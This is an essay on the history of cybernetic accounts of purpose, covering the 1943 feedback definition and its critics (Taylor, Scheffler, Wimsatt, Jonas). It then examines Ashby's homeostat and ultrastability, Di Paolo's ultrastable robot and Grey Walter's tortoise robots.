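One of his smaller complaints was that if any change with respect to the surroundings counts as behaviour, then a rock that lies still while leaves blow past it is behaving. This is true but hardly weakens the scheme, because its first division excludes the rock, which supplies no energy.

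Taylor's criticism of "correlation", a word the three men had used once and never defined, was more effective. He took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, so almost anything could count as purposeful. Nahas retells two of his counterexamples. If a clock happens to break down at midnight on the first of January, its hands have reached a final condition correlated in time with another event, so the clock counts as purposeful. If someone adds a weight to a roulette wheel, which its makers designed to have no purpose, the wheel also counts as purposeful.

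Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same volume of the journal, without Bigelow. They conceded the point about the wheel and revised their scheme to allow for passive behaviour that is purposeful, such as the movement of a weighted roulette wheel or a compass needle. The clock needs a different answer. The weighted wheel tends to stop in the same place however hard it is spun and wherever it starts. If someone had put the clock's hands back an hour on its last evening, they would have stopped at eleven instead of twelve. The definition could easily require that a goal be reached, as the wheel's is, from many starting points and in spite of interference, and the broken clock would then no longer be a counterexample.

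The requirement still admits many objects. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom wherever someone pushes it, so it counts as purposeful by the same standard as the compass. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this because their narrower class included only active objects controlled by their own errors, and a marble supplies no energy and makes no comparisons. But calling a thing "purposeful" then conveys very little about it, and their account relies almost entirely on the concept of negative feedback.

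Taylor's more serious objection was that one cannot identify the goal of a lifeless object without implicitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo reaches a ship, explodes, makes a hole in the hull and ends up as scrap on the seabed. It stands in a definite relation to something else at each stage, and people pick the hit or the hole as its goal because they know what navies want.

*The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback, opens with part of Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply. They imagined a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls drove the car. They held that a purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act", not from a study of what the acting object is made of.

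For the length of the chase they are surely right. The man on foot needs to know which way the car will turn, and the same assumption about its goal helps him predict this whether a driver or a set of controls is steering. Over a longer stretch, the two cars might behave differently. At the end of the road a human driver could get out and continue on foot, or he could recognise the man as his brother and brake, while simple steering controls would do neither. These differences are also behavioural, so there is still no need to look inside the driver or the controls, but one episode is seldom enough to show what the purpose is.

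Rosenblueth and Wiener also complained that Taylor had objected to almost everything in their paper without saying what he took purpose to be. Taylor accepted the criticism and gave his view in a rejoinder. Behaviour is purposeful, he wrote, if the agent wants a certain result and acts in the belief that this will help bring it about. He noted that a man need not watch his own behaviour to discover what he is after, which limits the claim that purpose must be recognisable from the act, at least for one's own purposes. He also pointed out that Rosenblueth and Wiener's thesis was virtually identical to the one in Perry's 1917 article, which had used the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

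It is less clear that this account excludes machines. Taylor allowed beliefs to be tacit. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Taylor said that similar remarks apply to desire. If sitting down is enough to show a belief about a chair, then a torpedo's turning left might be enough to show a belief about a ship. To exclude the torpedo, Taylor would have needed a stricter notion of belief or desire, which would also cast doubt on the man's belief about his chair. Taylor's point about choosing the goal is much harder to answer, and a sharper version of it appeared at the end of the decade.

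### Absent goals and too many goals

The philosopher Israel Scheffler set out two problems in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). The first is that a goal may not exist. A cat can wait beside a mousehole with no mouse behind it. The cat receives no signals from a mouse and will never reach a correlation with one in time or space, yet it seems to be after a mouse. Perry had seen the difficulty in 1918. His example, which Nahas connects with Scheffler's, was a search for a pin when there may be no pin around. He answered that the pin is hypothetical, just as one can describe a key by the lock it would fit if there were such a lock.

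Feedback theory has a simpler answer. A thermostat with a broken furnace keeps signalling for heat because it works from its dial setting and needs no signal from a warm room. The phrase "signals from the goal" was therefore a mistake, though a natural one for people thinking of torpedoes and aircraft, where the goal is an object that gives off noise or light. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, a much later defence of the feedback view, Yin treats organisms as collections of feedback systems that control what they perceive. On this view, the searcher's goal is to see a pin, and his present perceptions fall short of that whether or not a pin exists. This answer works, but it puts the goal inside the searcher, whose internal workings a strictly behaviouristic study was supposed to leave out.

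The second problem is that there may be too many goals. If the cat is after a mouse because it would pounce on one that came out, then it may also be after a bowl of cream, because it would go to one if somebody set it down. But nobody thinks the cat is crouching there to get cream.

A torpedo that steers by sound might be seeking the enemy ship, the loudest noise in the water, or a state in which its two microphones pick up equally loud sound. In an ordinary attack, all three goals lead to the same track, but an experimenter can separate them. If the experimenter tows a noisy decoy away from the ship and the torpedo follows the decoy, it was not seeking the ship as such. If the experimenter plays equal sounds into the two microphones and the torpedo runs straight on past everything, its goal was the balance between them. The goal identified this way may be very different from the one the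 navy intended.

Experiments can distinguish two goals only if someone can devise a test in which those goals would lead to different behaviour. The answer also depends on which tests are tried, and there are far more possible tests for a cat than for a torpedo. Scheffler's second problem therefore survives in the limited sense that a single stretch of behaviour fits many goals, and only further experiments can reduce the number. Rosenblueth and colleagues might not have minded that, since they never claimed that purpose could be inferred quickly from behaviour.

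### Feedback inside a closed box

Wimsatt (1970) observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that Taylor, Scheffler and other critics had criticised the black-box method and the word "teleological", while both they and their opponents had accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition. This was a serious gap, because the narrower definition depends heavily on that concept.

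One difficulty is that feedback may be impossible to detect from outside. Suppose an amplifier multiplies by 9 the difference between its input x and its own output y. Then y = 9(x − y), so y = 0.9x. A device with no feedback loop that multiplies its input by 0.9 gives the same output as the amplifier for every input. An observer who has only the input and output records cannot tell which device uses feedback.

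He can do better by adding a disturbance d to the output. The plain device then gives 0.9x + d, while the feedback device senses the change in its own output and gives 0.9x + 0.1d, removing nine-tenths of the disturbance. This is the same test as pushing the torpedo off course. It is good evidence of feedback but not proof, because a third device with no feedback loop might measure d directly and cancel nine-tenths of it before it reaches the output. From outside, that device would look like the feedback device until a disturbance came from somewhere it did not measure.

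Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves relied on more than inputs and outputs when they classified the snake, because they argued from the speed of nerve impulses. They could have kept to their method by having someone move the frog during the strike. But in general, whether a thing works by negative feedback depends on how its parts affect one another. The objection rules out defining teleological behaviour by inputs and outputs alone, but it doesn't challenge the view that the torpedo is purposive.

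### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas published a critique of cybernetics in 1953. He thought its supporters had confused serving a purpose with having one. He also called their vocabulary "intentionally ambiguous and metaphorical" because it let them switch between describing the machine and describing its maker.

Jonas's main example, which Nahas discusses, is a pilot steering a ship. Even when the pilot steers by instruments, everyone locates the purpose in him and not in a combination of him and the ship. If a servomechanism replaces him, a cybernetician has to say that the purpose lies in the whole arrangement of receptor, effector and the coupling between them. Jonas thought this absurd. If the pilot is only following orders, he is acting as a robot, and the purpose belongs to his commander. If the commander is following orders too, the purpose lies further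 up, and the series has to stop at someone with ends of his own. In a later work, Jonas found the source of such ends in life. A stone continues to exist without doing anything, but an organism must keep taking in food and air and rebuilding itself, so existing is already something it has to achieve.

He was right about where the goal came from. Engineers gave the torpedo its target, and "intrinsically purposeful" was a poor phrase for a machine that would attack their own ships if they wired it to. But the origin of a goal is a separate question from what controls the behaviour now. A hammer also serves a purpose, but somebody has to guide it to the nail at every stroke. Once the torpedo is in the water, the error in its course turns the rudder, and its designers need not know where the ship is, or even be alive. Asking only whether a machine serves a purpose or has one leaves out this difference.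 Rosenblueth and colleagues had drawn much the same distinction between the torpedo and the gun.

Jonas's positive account also has gaps. A candle flame lasts only while it keeps drawing in wax and air, but few people would say that it wants to go on burning. Many animals also sacrifice themselves for their offspring, so their own survival cannot be the goal that all their other goals serve. Nahas, who is otherwise close to Jonas, replaces bare survival with what he calls a way of life, the pattern in which an organism's goal-directed activities fit together from birth to death.

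Nahas argues that the 1943 definition gets the order of explanation backwards. An artefact has a purpose only because its maker or user already has purposes. He concludes that not all purposes can be borrowed in this way, and that we cannot explain a cat's purposes by treating the cat as a kind of torpedo. The first conclusion is sound, and it counts against anyone who thinks that all purpose comes from outside, a view that Nahas himself says cyberneticians implied but never stated. The second does not quite follow, because a cat and a torpedo can steer in the same way even if only the cat has goals of its own.

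The comparison cannot explain how any goal first arises. Perry had looked for an explanation in learning. He argued that an animal that fails and tries something else must have a persistent drive that both keeps it trying and determines what will count as success. The torpedo of 1943 has nothing like this drive. If its steering over-corrects and it misses, it will over-correct in the same way on the next run, and someone has to notice and change the value of k.

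## Ashby's homeostat: a machine that changes its own connections until it is stable

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that, unlike the torpedo, could alter its own connections when they failed. He called it the homeostat, after Cannon's homeostasis. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, dates its construction to 1947.

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) described the homeostat at length and explained what he meant it to show. His standard example was a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the flames, stalk them as if they were a mouse, or walk almost into them. The grown cat sits where the warmth is moderate, moves closer when the fire burns low, and jumps away if a hot coal falls out. Ashby assumed that the cat's nervous system is a determinate machine. He refused to explain any action by its later benefit, because apparent purpose was what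 he wanted to explain. He therefore had to say how a determinate machine can come to behave suitably in conditions that nobody has set it up for.

Ashby put the number of human genes at about 50,000 and the number of nerve cells at 10,000,000,000, so there are far too few genes to specify every connection. A designer could not supply "correct" nerve cells one at a time either, because whether an action is correct depends on how it fits with everything else that is going on. If an engine driver closes the throttle by bending his elbow, for example, the same movement will open it once he crosses to the other side of the cab. The parts therefore have to adjust to one another.

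### Adaptation as staying within limits

Ashby wanted a definition of "suitable" that did not depend on what an experimenter thinks an animal ought to do. He called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the animal's essential variables within the limits it needs to survive. Blood sugar, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, he said. When it drops below about 0.07, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, the liver turns stored glycogen into glucose, and the level rises again. For the cat at the fire, the essential variable is the temperature of its skin. The cat has to move its whole body to control this, so the feedback loop passes through the room, but Ashby saw no difference in principle between the two cases, since in both being adapted means being part of a stable system.

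In the lecture slides *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, Di Paolo (2006) asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal and, if the animal survives, in what sense the variable was essential. Ashby had most of an answer. He said a warning has to come before the variable reaches its lethal value, as it does for blood sugar at 0.07 per cent, and the animal has to be able to sense it. He cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, so damage to her body did not change what she was doing. At the age of one she had broken and dislocated her arm without complaint, and her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

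Di Paolo's wider complaint, that Ashby equated adaptation with survival, is harder to answer. Ashby tried to show that his definition covered civilised life by going through the parts of a motor car. He pointed out that the roof keeps the passengers' skin dry and the brakes limit the stress on their bones. The argument is convincing for brakes but less so for activities such as learning the violin, where it is difficult to name the essential variable being protected.

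### The apparatus

The homeostat had four identical units. Each had a magnet on top that swung on a pivot, and an onlooker watched how far each magnet turned from its central position. Each magnet carried a wire that dipped into a trough of water. Electrodes at the two ends of the trough made the voltage change steadily along the water, so the voltage the wire picked up depended on the magnet's angle. A vacuum tube turned this voltage into a current roughly proportional to that angle, and the current reversed direction when the magnet swung to the other side of center.

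Each unit sent its current to the other three, and could also feed it back to itself. The currents ran through coils around the receiving magnet and turned it. If x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are the four angles, the push on the first magnet was roughly proportional to

a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄

and the other three magnets followed the same pattern. Two controls set each of the numbers a. A commutator fixed its sign by reversing the current or leaving it alone, and a potentiometer fixed its size by letting through only a fraction of the current. With four units, four coils on each and two controls for every coil, there were 32 settings.

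At some settings, the magnets moved to the centre and stayed there, and if someone pushed one aside, all four moved in a co-ordinated way back to the centre. At others, every movement of one magnet drove the rest further out, and the system was unstable. So far, this is an ordinary feedback machine whose stability depends on how someone sets the knobs.

Ashby then added a telephone-exchange stepping switch to each unit, which could take over from the hand controls. Each switch had 25 positions, and each position put different components into the circuit, giving different values of a. He took these values from a published table of random numbers so that he could not be accused of choosing good ones. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its current became strong enough to close a relay, which let that unit's switch advance one position every two or three seconds for as long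 as the magnet stayed out. The four switches together had 390,625 combinations of positions, though some of them had the same effect.

### From disturbance to a new equilibrium

Ashby's simplest record comes from a single unit that fed its output back into itself. The push on its magnet was then just a times x, so the feedback was negative if a was negative and positive if a was positive. At the start a was negative, and when Ashby pushed the magnet aside it came straight back.

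He then reversed the connection by hand. This changed the sign of *a*, and the magnet swung away from the centre until, at 45 degrees, the relay closed. The switch moved one position, and the new value happened to suit the reversed wiring, so the magnet returned to the centre and the relay opened. Ashby pushed the magnet again to check, and it came back. When he reversed the connection a second time, the magnet kept swinging away at the next three switch positions. The fourth brought it back, and the switch stopped there.

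Ashby called such a system ultrastable. It changes its own connections whenever an essential variable leaves its limits, and stops changing them once it is stable. It has two feedback loops. The first runs continuously and fast among the magnets and corrects small disturbances. The second runs from a magnet through the relay and the switch to the values of a, and so changes how the first loop makes its corrections. The second loop works "intermittently and at a much slower order of speed", in Ashby's wording of 1960, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reprints.

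The slow loop has to give each setting time to take effect. If the switch moved every tenth of a second, it would pass over a good setting before the magnet had time to return to the centre. But if it waited ten minutes at each position, a bad setting could do a great deal of harm.

Ashby's example of the difference between stable and ultrastable was an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level. Suppose a mechanic connects it to the ailerons, the flaps that roll the aircraft, the wrong way round. After the first gust an ordinary automatic pilot will increase the roll, and it will go on increasing it until the crash. A homeostat in its place would also begin by increasing the roll, but once the roll was large enough its switches would start to move, and they would go on moving until a setting brought the wings level. (A passenger might still prefer the mechanic to get the wiring right,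 because Ashby's machine does nothing until the roll is already large, and its next setting may be no better.)

Grey Walter jokingly called the homeostat *Machina sopora*, roughly "the sleepy machine". The name fits because a homeostat that has become stable does nothing more until somebody disturbs it.

The machine was also determinate. Ashby used the table of random numbers once, to choose the components, and after that nothing in the circuit was random. The four angles and the four switch positions fixed what would happen next, so an exact copy given the same pushes would have gone through the same positions. But someone who could see only the magnets would have seen them respond one way all morning and another way all afternoon, with nothing in their movements to account for the change. Ashby thought this explained an old quarrel about whether living things are determinate or can change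 spontaneously. People who call them spontaneous are thinking only of the variables they can observe, while those who call them determinate have all the variables in mind. This reconciles the two descriptions, though anyone who believes in a stronger kind of spontaneity will say that Ashby has explained only why determinate things can look spontaneous.

### Reversing a connection

In a more demanding test, Ashby joined three units in a ring: unit 1 acted on unit 2, unit 2 on unit 3, and unit 3 on unit 1. In the table, a plus sign means that the second magnet moves the same way as the first, and a minus sign means the opposite way. Multiplying the signs gives the effect of a movement after one trip round the ring.

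| Stage | 1 on 2 (set by the switch) | 2 on 3 (set by hand) | 3 on 1 (fixed) | Round the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | + | + | − | − (opposes the movement) |
| After Ashby's reversal | + | − | − | + (adds to it) |
| After the switch has moved | − | − | − | − (opposes it) |

Ashby reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 3, which made the ring unstable. The switch could not undo this because it had no control over that connection. It kept changing the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 until that was reversed as well. The two reversals cancelled out, and the switch stopped when the magnets came back within their limits. The machine became stable again without locating the fault.

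Ashby compared this with an operation that the physiologist Marina had performed on a monkey more than thirty years earlier. Marina detached two of the muscles that turn the eyeball and swapped them, so that the muscle that had turned the eye outwards now turned it inwards. When the wound healed, he was surprised to find that the monkey's two eyes still moved together. Ashby regarded the eye muscles as part of the cerebral cortex's environment, so he thought the cortex could compensate for crossed muscles just as it could for a reversed lever. To apply his theory, he had to assume, without direct evidence, that a failure of the eyes to move together produces enough excitation in the brain to change connections. He admitted that physiologists had found almost no direct evidence in living tissue of the switch-like variables his theory required, but added that nobody seemed to have looked for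 them systematically.

### Tying two magnets together

Ashby had built the controls to produce the reversal, so a critic could say that he had prepared the machine for it. He therefore tried complications that nobody had thought of until the homeostat was finished. In one test, he joined the magnets of units 1 and 2 with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. The three units in use had been stable, but they became unstable with the fibre in place. The switches moved, and the machine settled at a new combination.

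Ashby then removed the fibre, and the machine became unstable again. The new settings had worked only because the two magnets were tied together. An engineer who found those settings without knowing about the fibre would have thought them badly chosen.

This is better evidence for Ashby's principle than the reversal, because it shows that the designer does not have to foresee the difficulty. It also shows that each success is narrow, since the settings suited one set of conditions and the machine had no tendency to find settings that would keep working when the conditions changed.

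### Training by punishment

Ashby also trained the homeostat. He pushed magnet 1 and wanted magnet 2 to move the opposite way. If it moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing magnet 3 to an extreme position, which made the switches move. Magnet 2 moved the wrong way on the first two tests, and he punished the machine each time. On the next three tests, magnet 2 moved the right way.

Two punishments are about what one would expect by chance. If roughly half of the settings make magnet 2 move in the opposite direction, finding one of them takes two new settings on average. The important result is that the right response lasted once it appeared, because nothing made the switches move any more.

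Ashby compared this with an experiment in which the psychologist O. H. Mowrer put a rat in a box whose metal floor gave it shocks. Pressing a pedal in the box turned off the current. The rat ran about, jumped, squealed and bit the floor until it happened to press the pedal, and after ten trials it usually went straight to it. In Ashby's terms, any connections in the rat's brain that did not lead it to press the pedal left the shock on, and the shock kept changing them.

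In both cases the trainer is part of the feedback loop, because the result he returns depends on what the animal or machine has done. Ashby noted that a simple device could do the trainer's job. He contrasted this kind of training with Pavlov's experiments, in which there was no loop because the dog got its food after the buzzer whatever it did.

Ashby set the standard of success in the training experiment, and the machine had no record of it. Its circuits registered only that magnet 3 had gone too far. Elsewhere in the book he showed how easily someone can change the goal of an ultrastable machine without changing its limits. Suppose the machine keeps an internal quantity between 0 and 10, and a sensor sets that quantity to 5v − 20, where v is some outside variable. The machine will then settle only when v lies between 4 and 6. If someone changes the sensor to transmit 5v + 5, the same machine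 will hold v between −1 and 1. Similarly, a light-seeking machine fitted with a red filter will seek out red places, and with a green filter, green ones.

In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues had described machines that steer towards a goal by a fixed method. The homeostat could replace its method, but Ashby had set its goal himself by fixing the 45-degree limit. In animals, he attributed such limits to natural selection. A mutation might produce a nerve mechanism that changed state when the animal was in distress. If that change affected the animal's behaviour, the animal might be slightly more likely to survive, and later mutations could add more such mechanisms. On this account, limits could arise without a designer, which the torpedo could not illustrate.

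### Is it learning, and is it more than luck?

Ashby presented the homeostat at the ninth Macy conference in March 1952, in a talk listed as "Homeostasis" among his publications at ashby.info. The discussion centered on whether such a machine learns, and whether it searches for equilibrium or only reaches it by chance. Ashby answers both questions in his book of the same year.

Ashby made only modest claims about the homeostat's ability to learn. He pointed out that a car also behaves differently after an accident, which is why most psychologists count a change as learning only if the later behaviour is better adapted. The homeostat meets that criterion because it replaces unstable connections with stable ones and keeps them, and he called this "rudimentary" learning and memory. He also listed two ways it falls short of an animal. A puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day, whereas the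 homeostat fails completely until it succeeds completely. And if the homeostat adapts to a second environment and then returns to the first, it has to start again from nothing, whereas a child who learns what two times three is does not forget two times two.

The loss of old solutions seems the more serious of these. The machine keeps nothing from its history except the present position of its switches, so it cannot use past successes as a guide to new problems. It adapts, in that failed responses lead to lasting changes in how it responds, but a psychologist could reasonably require more before calling this "learning".

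Jeffrey Goldstein, in his introduction to a reprint of Ashby (1962), *Principles of the self-organizing system*, holds that anything new in the homeostat's behaviour came purely from the random values on its upper level, not from any inborn tendency to change. He is right about where the new settings came from, but he leaves out the relay, which kept stable settings and dropped unstable ones. If only chance had been involved, the machine would have dropped both equally readily. Ashby compared the process to natural selection, in which variation is blind but survival depends on how well the result works.

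The search was still poor, because the failure of one setting did not help the machine choose the next. Ashby included this limitation in his definition of trial and error, in which each trial is "not specially related to the preceding, nor better than it, but only different". He also claimed that living organisms have to be ultrastable. He argued that if an animal responds regularly in one way and later just as regularly in another, something inside it must have stayed constant, changed, and then stayed constant again, as the homeostat's switches do.

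The argument is sound within its limits, but it does not show that animals try things in no useful order, and Ashby's own example suggests that they sometimes follow one. The zoologist H. S. Jennings let a cloud of carmine grains drift over *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives in a tube in ponds. It bent to one side, and when this did not help, it briefly reversed the current of water that brings in its food. Then it contracted into its tube, and after many contractions it tore itself loose and swam away. It usually tried these reactions in this order, from the least disruptive to the most. Once it had begun to contract, it contracted immediately whenever the carmine returned, without bending first. *Stentor* does keep changing its behaviour until the trouble stops, as Ashby said, but a table of random numbers would not provide this order.

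Ashby knew that the homeostat could also fail completely. It corrects an error only after the error has grown, so it cannot avoid a sudden disaster. He imagined connecting it to a powerful spring that would drag the magnets away if they passed through one position. The machine would do nothing to avoid that position, because nothing goes wrong until it gets there. Wiener's predictor, by contrast, was designed to act on what was about to happen.

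Ashby took such failures as support for his theory, because animals fail in the same conditions. A stalking cat relies on the bird having no warning, and a tasteless poison works because it gives the animal no reason to stop eating. This is fair evidence that the machine resembles an animal in some respects, but many poor designs would also fail in those conditions. People can also avoid poisons they have never tasted, because someone has told them about the danger.

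### A thousand parts

The four magnets usually settled after a few moves of the switches, but Ashby wanted to explain the brain, so he calculated how long a much larger machine would take. He assumed a machine of N parts, each with a probability p of becoming stable in any given second. He then compared three arrangements, calculating the time each would take with 1,000 parts and a probability of one half.

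| Arrangement | Average time in seconds | With N = 1,000 and p = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| All parts must succeed in the same second | (1/p)^N | 2^1000 seconds, about 3 × 10^291 centuries |
| Each part starts once the one before it has succeeded | N/p | 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes |
| All parts work at once and independently | of the order of 1/p | 2 seconds for a typical part |

(Ashby printed about 8 minutes for the second case and half a second for the third, because he multiplied by p where his formulas divide by it. In the third case, the slowest of the thousand parts would take about 11 seconds on average. None of this affects his conclusion.)

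The chance of success for each part is the same in all three arrangements. The enormous difference comes from what happens to a part that has already succeeded. If every part acts on every other, a part that has become stable will lose its stability when its neighbours change, so all the progress disappears unless the rest succeed at the same moment. If the parts are separate, each success lasts. Ashby illustrated this with the last digits of car number plates. Someone who waits for ten cars in a row to end in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 will have to watch about 10,000,000,000 cars. If he is content to wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, with any number of other cars in between, he needs about a hundred. (Ashby said fifty.)

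The formula also shows why the real homeostat gave no sign of the problem. For four parts with even chances, (1/p)^N is only 16.

Adding environments causes the same problem as adding parts. In another experiment, Ashby repeatedly reversed a connection by hand, so that the machine faced two environments in turn. It discarded a setting that suited only one of them and kept the next, which happened to suit both. But if each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and the machine takes a second on average to find one that suits a single environment, it will take about a minute and a half to find one that suits three environments and 3.2 billion centuries to find one that suits twenty.

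A small number of switches can give a machine a vast number of possible settings. Ashby calculated that a man who used ten new patterns of behaviour every second for seventy years, without repeating one, would need only 35 two-way switches to supply them, because 2 to the power 35 is more than 34 billion. The problem was that a machine could easily contain a good setting but have no realistic chance of reaching it.

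This weakens one of the book's most attractive claims. Ashby had argued that a designer who wants to make an ordinary system of a thousand variables stable must adjust at least a thousand quantities correctly, but that an ultrastable system of the same size needs only about six things specified, such as what its essential variables are and where the alarms go off. He thought that this explained how a modest number of genes could produce an adaptable brain. The saving is real, but the machine has to pay for it in search time, and if all its parts are connected it can never pay. (Ashby later treated what a regulator needs as a question about information.)

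Ashby therefore had to give up the idea that every part of the machine acts on every other part. Complete separation, which does occur in simple animals, would not work either. The zoologist G. Parker fed pieces of meat and pieces of filter paper soaked in meat juice to one side of a sea anemone's mouth, and after eight or ten trials the tentacles on that side took only the meat. The tentacles on the other side had learned nothing and had to go through the same trials. An animal made up entirely of such independent parts would adapt quickly, but Ashby pointed out that it could not represent a complex organism, whose actions have to be coordinated, as when someone chewing keeps his tongue out of the way of his teeth.

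Ashby wanted a system whose parts are connected at some times and not at others. An experienced driver, for example, can steer or change gear without one disturbing the other, and can also combine them on a bend. When a learner tries to change gear, the car heads for the pavement, because his steering and gear-changing still interfere with each other. Ashby proposed that many of the brain's variables stay constant for much of the time. While a variable is constant it passes on no changes, so the parts on either side of it are temporarily independent and can keep the adaptations they have made. Much of the rest of his book deals with systems of this kind. Di Paolo describes the general form as a "multistable" system, made up of subsystems that are each ultrastable.

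This makes a solution possible for a large machine, but only if the problem divides in roughly the same way as the machine. If every part of the environment depends on every other, the parts of the machine will keep disturbing one another through the environment even when no wires connect them. Ashby acknowledged that environments with many closely linked variables are the hardest for an ultrastable system, and added that people also find such problems the hardest.

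### An ultrastable robot

In 2000, Di Paolo applied the principle to a more complex system, a robot that moved towards light under the control of a small artificial neural network. Its essential variables were the activity levels of its artificial neurons, rather than temperature or blood sugar. When a neuron was too active or not active enough, its connections began to change. Di Paolo used artificial evolution, which repeatedly selects the best of a set of designs and varies them, to produce robots that could find a light in ordinary conditions while keeping their neurons' activity within limits.

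He then swapped the left and right light sensors, as if the robot were wearing inverting spectacles. Its neurons went outside their limits, the connections started to change, and the robot eventually moved towards the light again, although evolution had never selected for coping with swapped sensors. The result is much like the homeostat's compensation for a reversed connection, but in a machine that moves around and has to find a light.

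The experiment succeeded partly because Di Paolo used evolution to select for stable neurons and light-seeking together, whereas Ashby left such a link to chance. A robot standing in the dark could also have neurons within their limits, but the joint selection made it likely that a robot that regained its internal stability would also seek light again. The experiment is good evidence that ultrastability can restore a behaviour the machine already had, and weaker evidence that it can produce a new one. It is also little evidence of how well ultrastability would work in larger networks, because the network was small and only one thing had changed.

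In 2006, Di Paolo wrote that there were not many ultrastable robots, and that people in artificial intelligence and robotics had hardly taken up Ashby's ideas in practice. But Asaro says that the homeostat's model of goal-directed search has become central in artificial intelligence. They can both be right, because most of the search methods engineers later used measure how good each attempt is and look for the next one near the best so far. Ashby's relay could only register that a magnet was outside its limits, so the homeostat discarded a setting that had nearly worked just as it discarded any other failure.

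## Grey Walter's tortoises: simple circuits and behaviour that is hard to forecast

Grey Walter, who had joked about the homeostat being sleepy, wanted a machine that would keep exploring a room by itself. He was head of physiology at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, where he studied the brain's electrical rhythms. Between the spring of 1948 and the end of 1949, he built two such machines in a back room of his house with the help of his wife Vivian, also a brain researcher. He named them Elmer and Elsie, and people called them tortoises. Each was a small three-wheeled vehicle under a shell. In *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), the roboticist Owen Holland worked out what they could do from notes, photographs and circuit diagrams in the Institute's archives.

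### Few parts, many connections

Like Ashby, Walter put the number of cells in the brain at about ten billion. A model with that many parts would have been too large and expensive, and would have used too much power. He supposed that the brain's abilities might depend less on the number of its units than on how richly they are connected. He estimated that 1,000 elements could be connected in about 10^300,000 ways. His figure is roughly right if each element may or may not drive each of the others. There are then 1,000 × 999 possible one-way links, each present or absent, which makes 2^999,000 patterns. Two elements have only two possible links and so four patterns, three have 64, and ten have about 10^27.

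Walter counted seven modes of behaviour for two elements, A and B. With no link between them, neither may be active, or only A, or only B, or both. Links add three more modes: A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other and the behaviour alternates between A's kind and B's. An onlooker can tell the first four modes apart by watching, but Walter noted that identifying the other three would require interfering with the machine. Philosophers met the same difficulty nearly twenty years later, when they asked how anyone could detect feedback inside a closed box.

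These counts don't show how many of the patterns are useful. Walter allowed for many millions that would be lethal or ineffective, but subtracting millions from 10^300,000 barely changes it, and the useful patterns could still be a tiny fraction of the total. Ashby's machine had to find a good pattern by blind search, whereas Walter chose his tortoises' connections himself. He could therefore use them to test whether a few well-connected parts are enough for lifelike behaviour, but not to find out how a brain gets the right connections.

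Walter wanted the model to act like an animal and did not care whether it looked like one. He listed thirteen attributes it should have in some measure, including exploration, goal-seeking, the avoidance of dilemmas and "free-will in the sense of unpredictability". Holland points out that six of the thirteen, among them memory and learning, belong to a circuit Walter designed later.

### Craik's visit

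Walter traced the idea of a free-moving, goal-seeking machine to a wartime talk with Kenneth Craik. Craik had come to Bristol with complicated curves of air gunners' aiming errors, which he wanted to run through the Institute's automatic analyser. Both men were thinking about target-seeking missiles and scanning devices, and Walter later combined the two ideas in the tortoise. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, adds that Craik suggested during this visit that the brain's electrical rhythm might be a kind of scanner, which sensory signals could affect. Walter modelled this idea with the tortoise's rotating eye, which stops when it meets a light.

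Walter also shared Craik's method, though Craik died before Walter built anything. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes this "synthetic method" as testing theories of behaviour by building machines. Walter set three conditions for a model of something mysterious. The investigator must already know several features of the mystery, the model must reproduce them with the fewest possible working parts, and it must then produce further features, either as predictions or as unexpected combinations. The last condition matters most, because a machine that did only what its builder had planned would not test his theory.

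### Two valves and two relays

A tortoise has a single front wheel that both drives and steers. One motor rolls the wheel, and another turns it about a vertical spindle, always in the same direction and through full circles. The photocell sits on top of this spindle behind a shroud, so it receives light only from the direction the wheel points. The shell hangs on a rubber mount, and when something pushes the shell aside, a stick touches a ring and closes a switch.

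Two valves (vacuum tubes, which here amplify the photocell's signal) and two relays connect these two sensors to the two motors. Each valve controls one relay, which sends current to the driving motor when the relay is on and to the steering motor when it is off. Relay 2 draws current directly from the battery, but the current for relay 1 first passes through a small headlamp and a resistor, which leaves only enough to run a motor at about half speed. This wiring determines the motor speeds in each condition.

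| Condition | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed |
| Moderate light | On | On | Full speed | Stopped |
| Bright light | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed |
| Shell pushed aside | Alternates | Alternates, opposite to relay 1 | Half, then full | Full, then half |

None of the four patterns uses the remaining combination, with both relays off, which would leave the tortoise turning its wheel on the spot.

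The website *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) explains how light switches the relays. In the dark, the first valve passes enough current to hold relay 1 on. This current also keeps the voltage supplied to the second valve low, so relay 2 stays off. Moderate light reduces the first valve's current slightly. The change is too small to release relay 1, but the second valve amplifies it again, enough to turn relay 2 on. Relay 1 releases only in much stronger light, because only one valve amplifies its signal.

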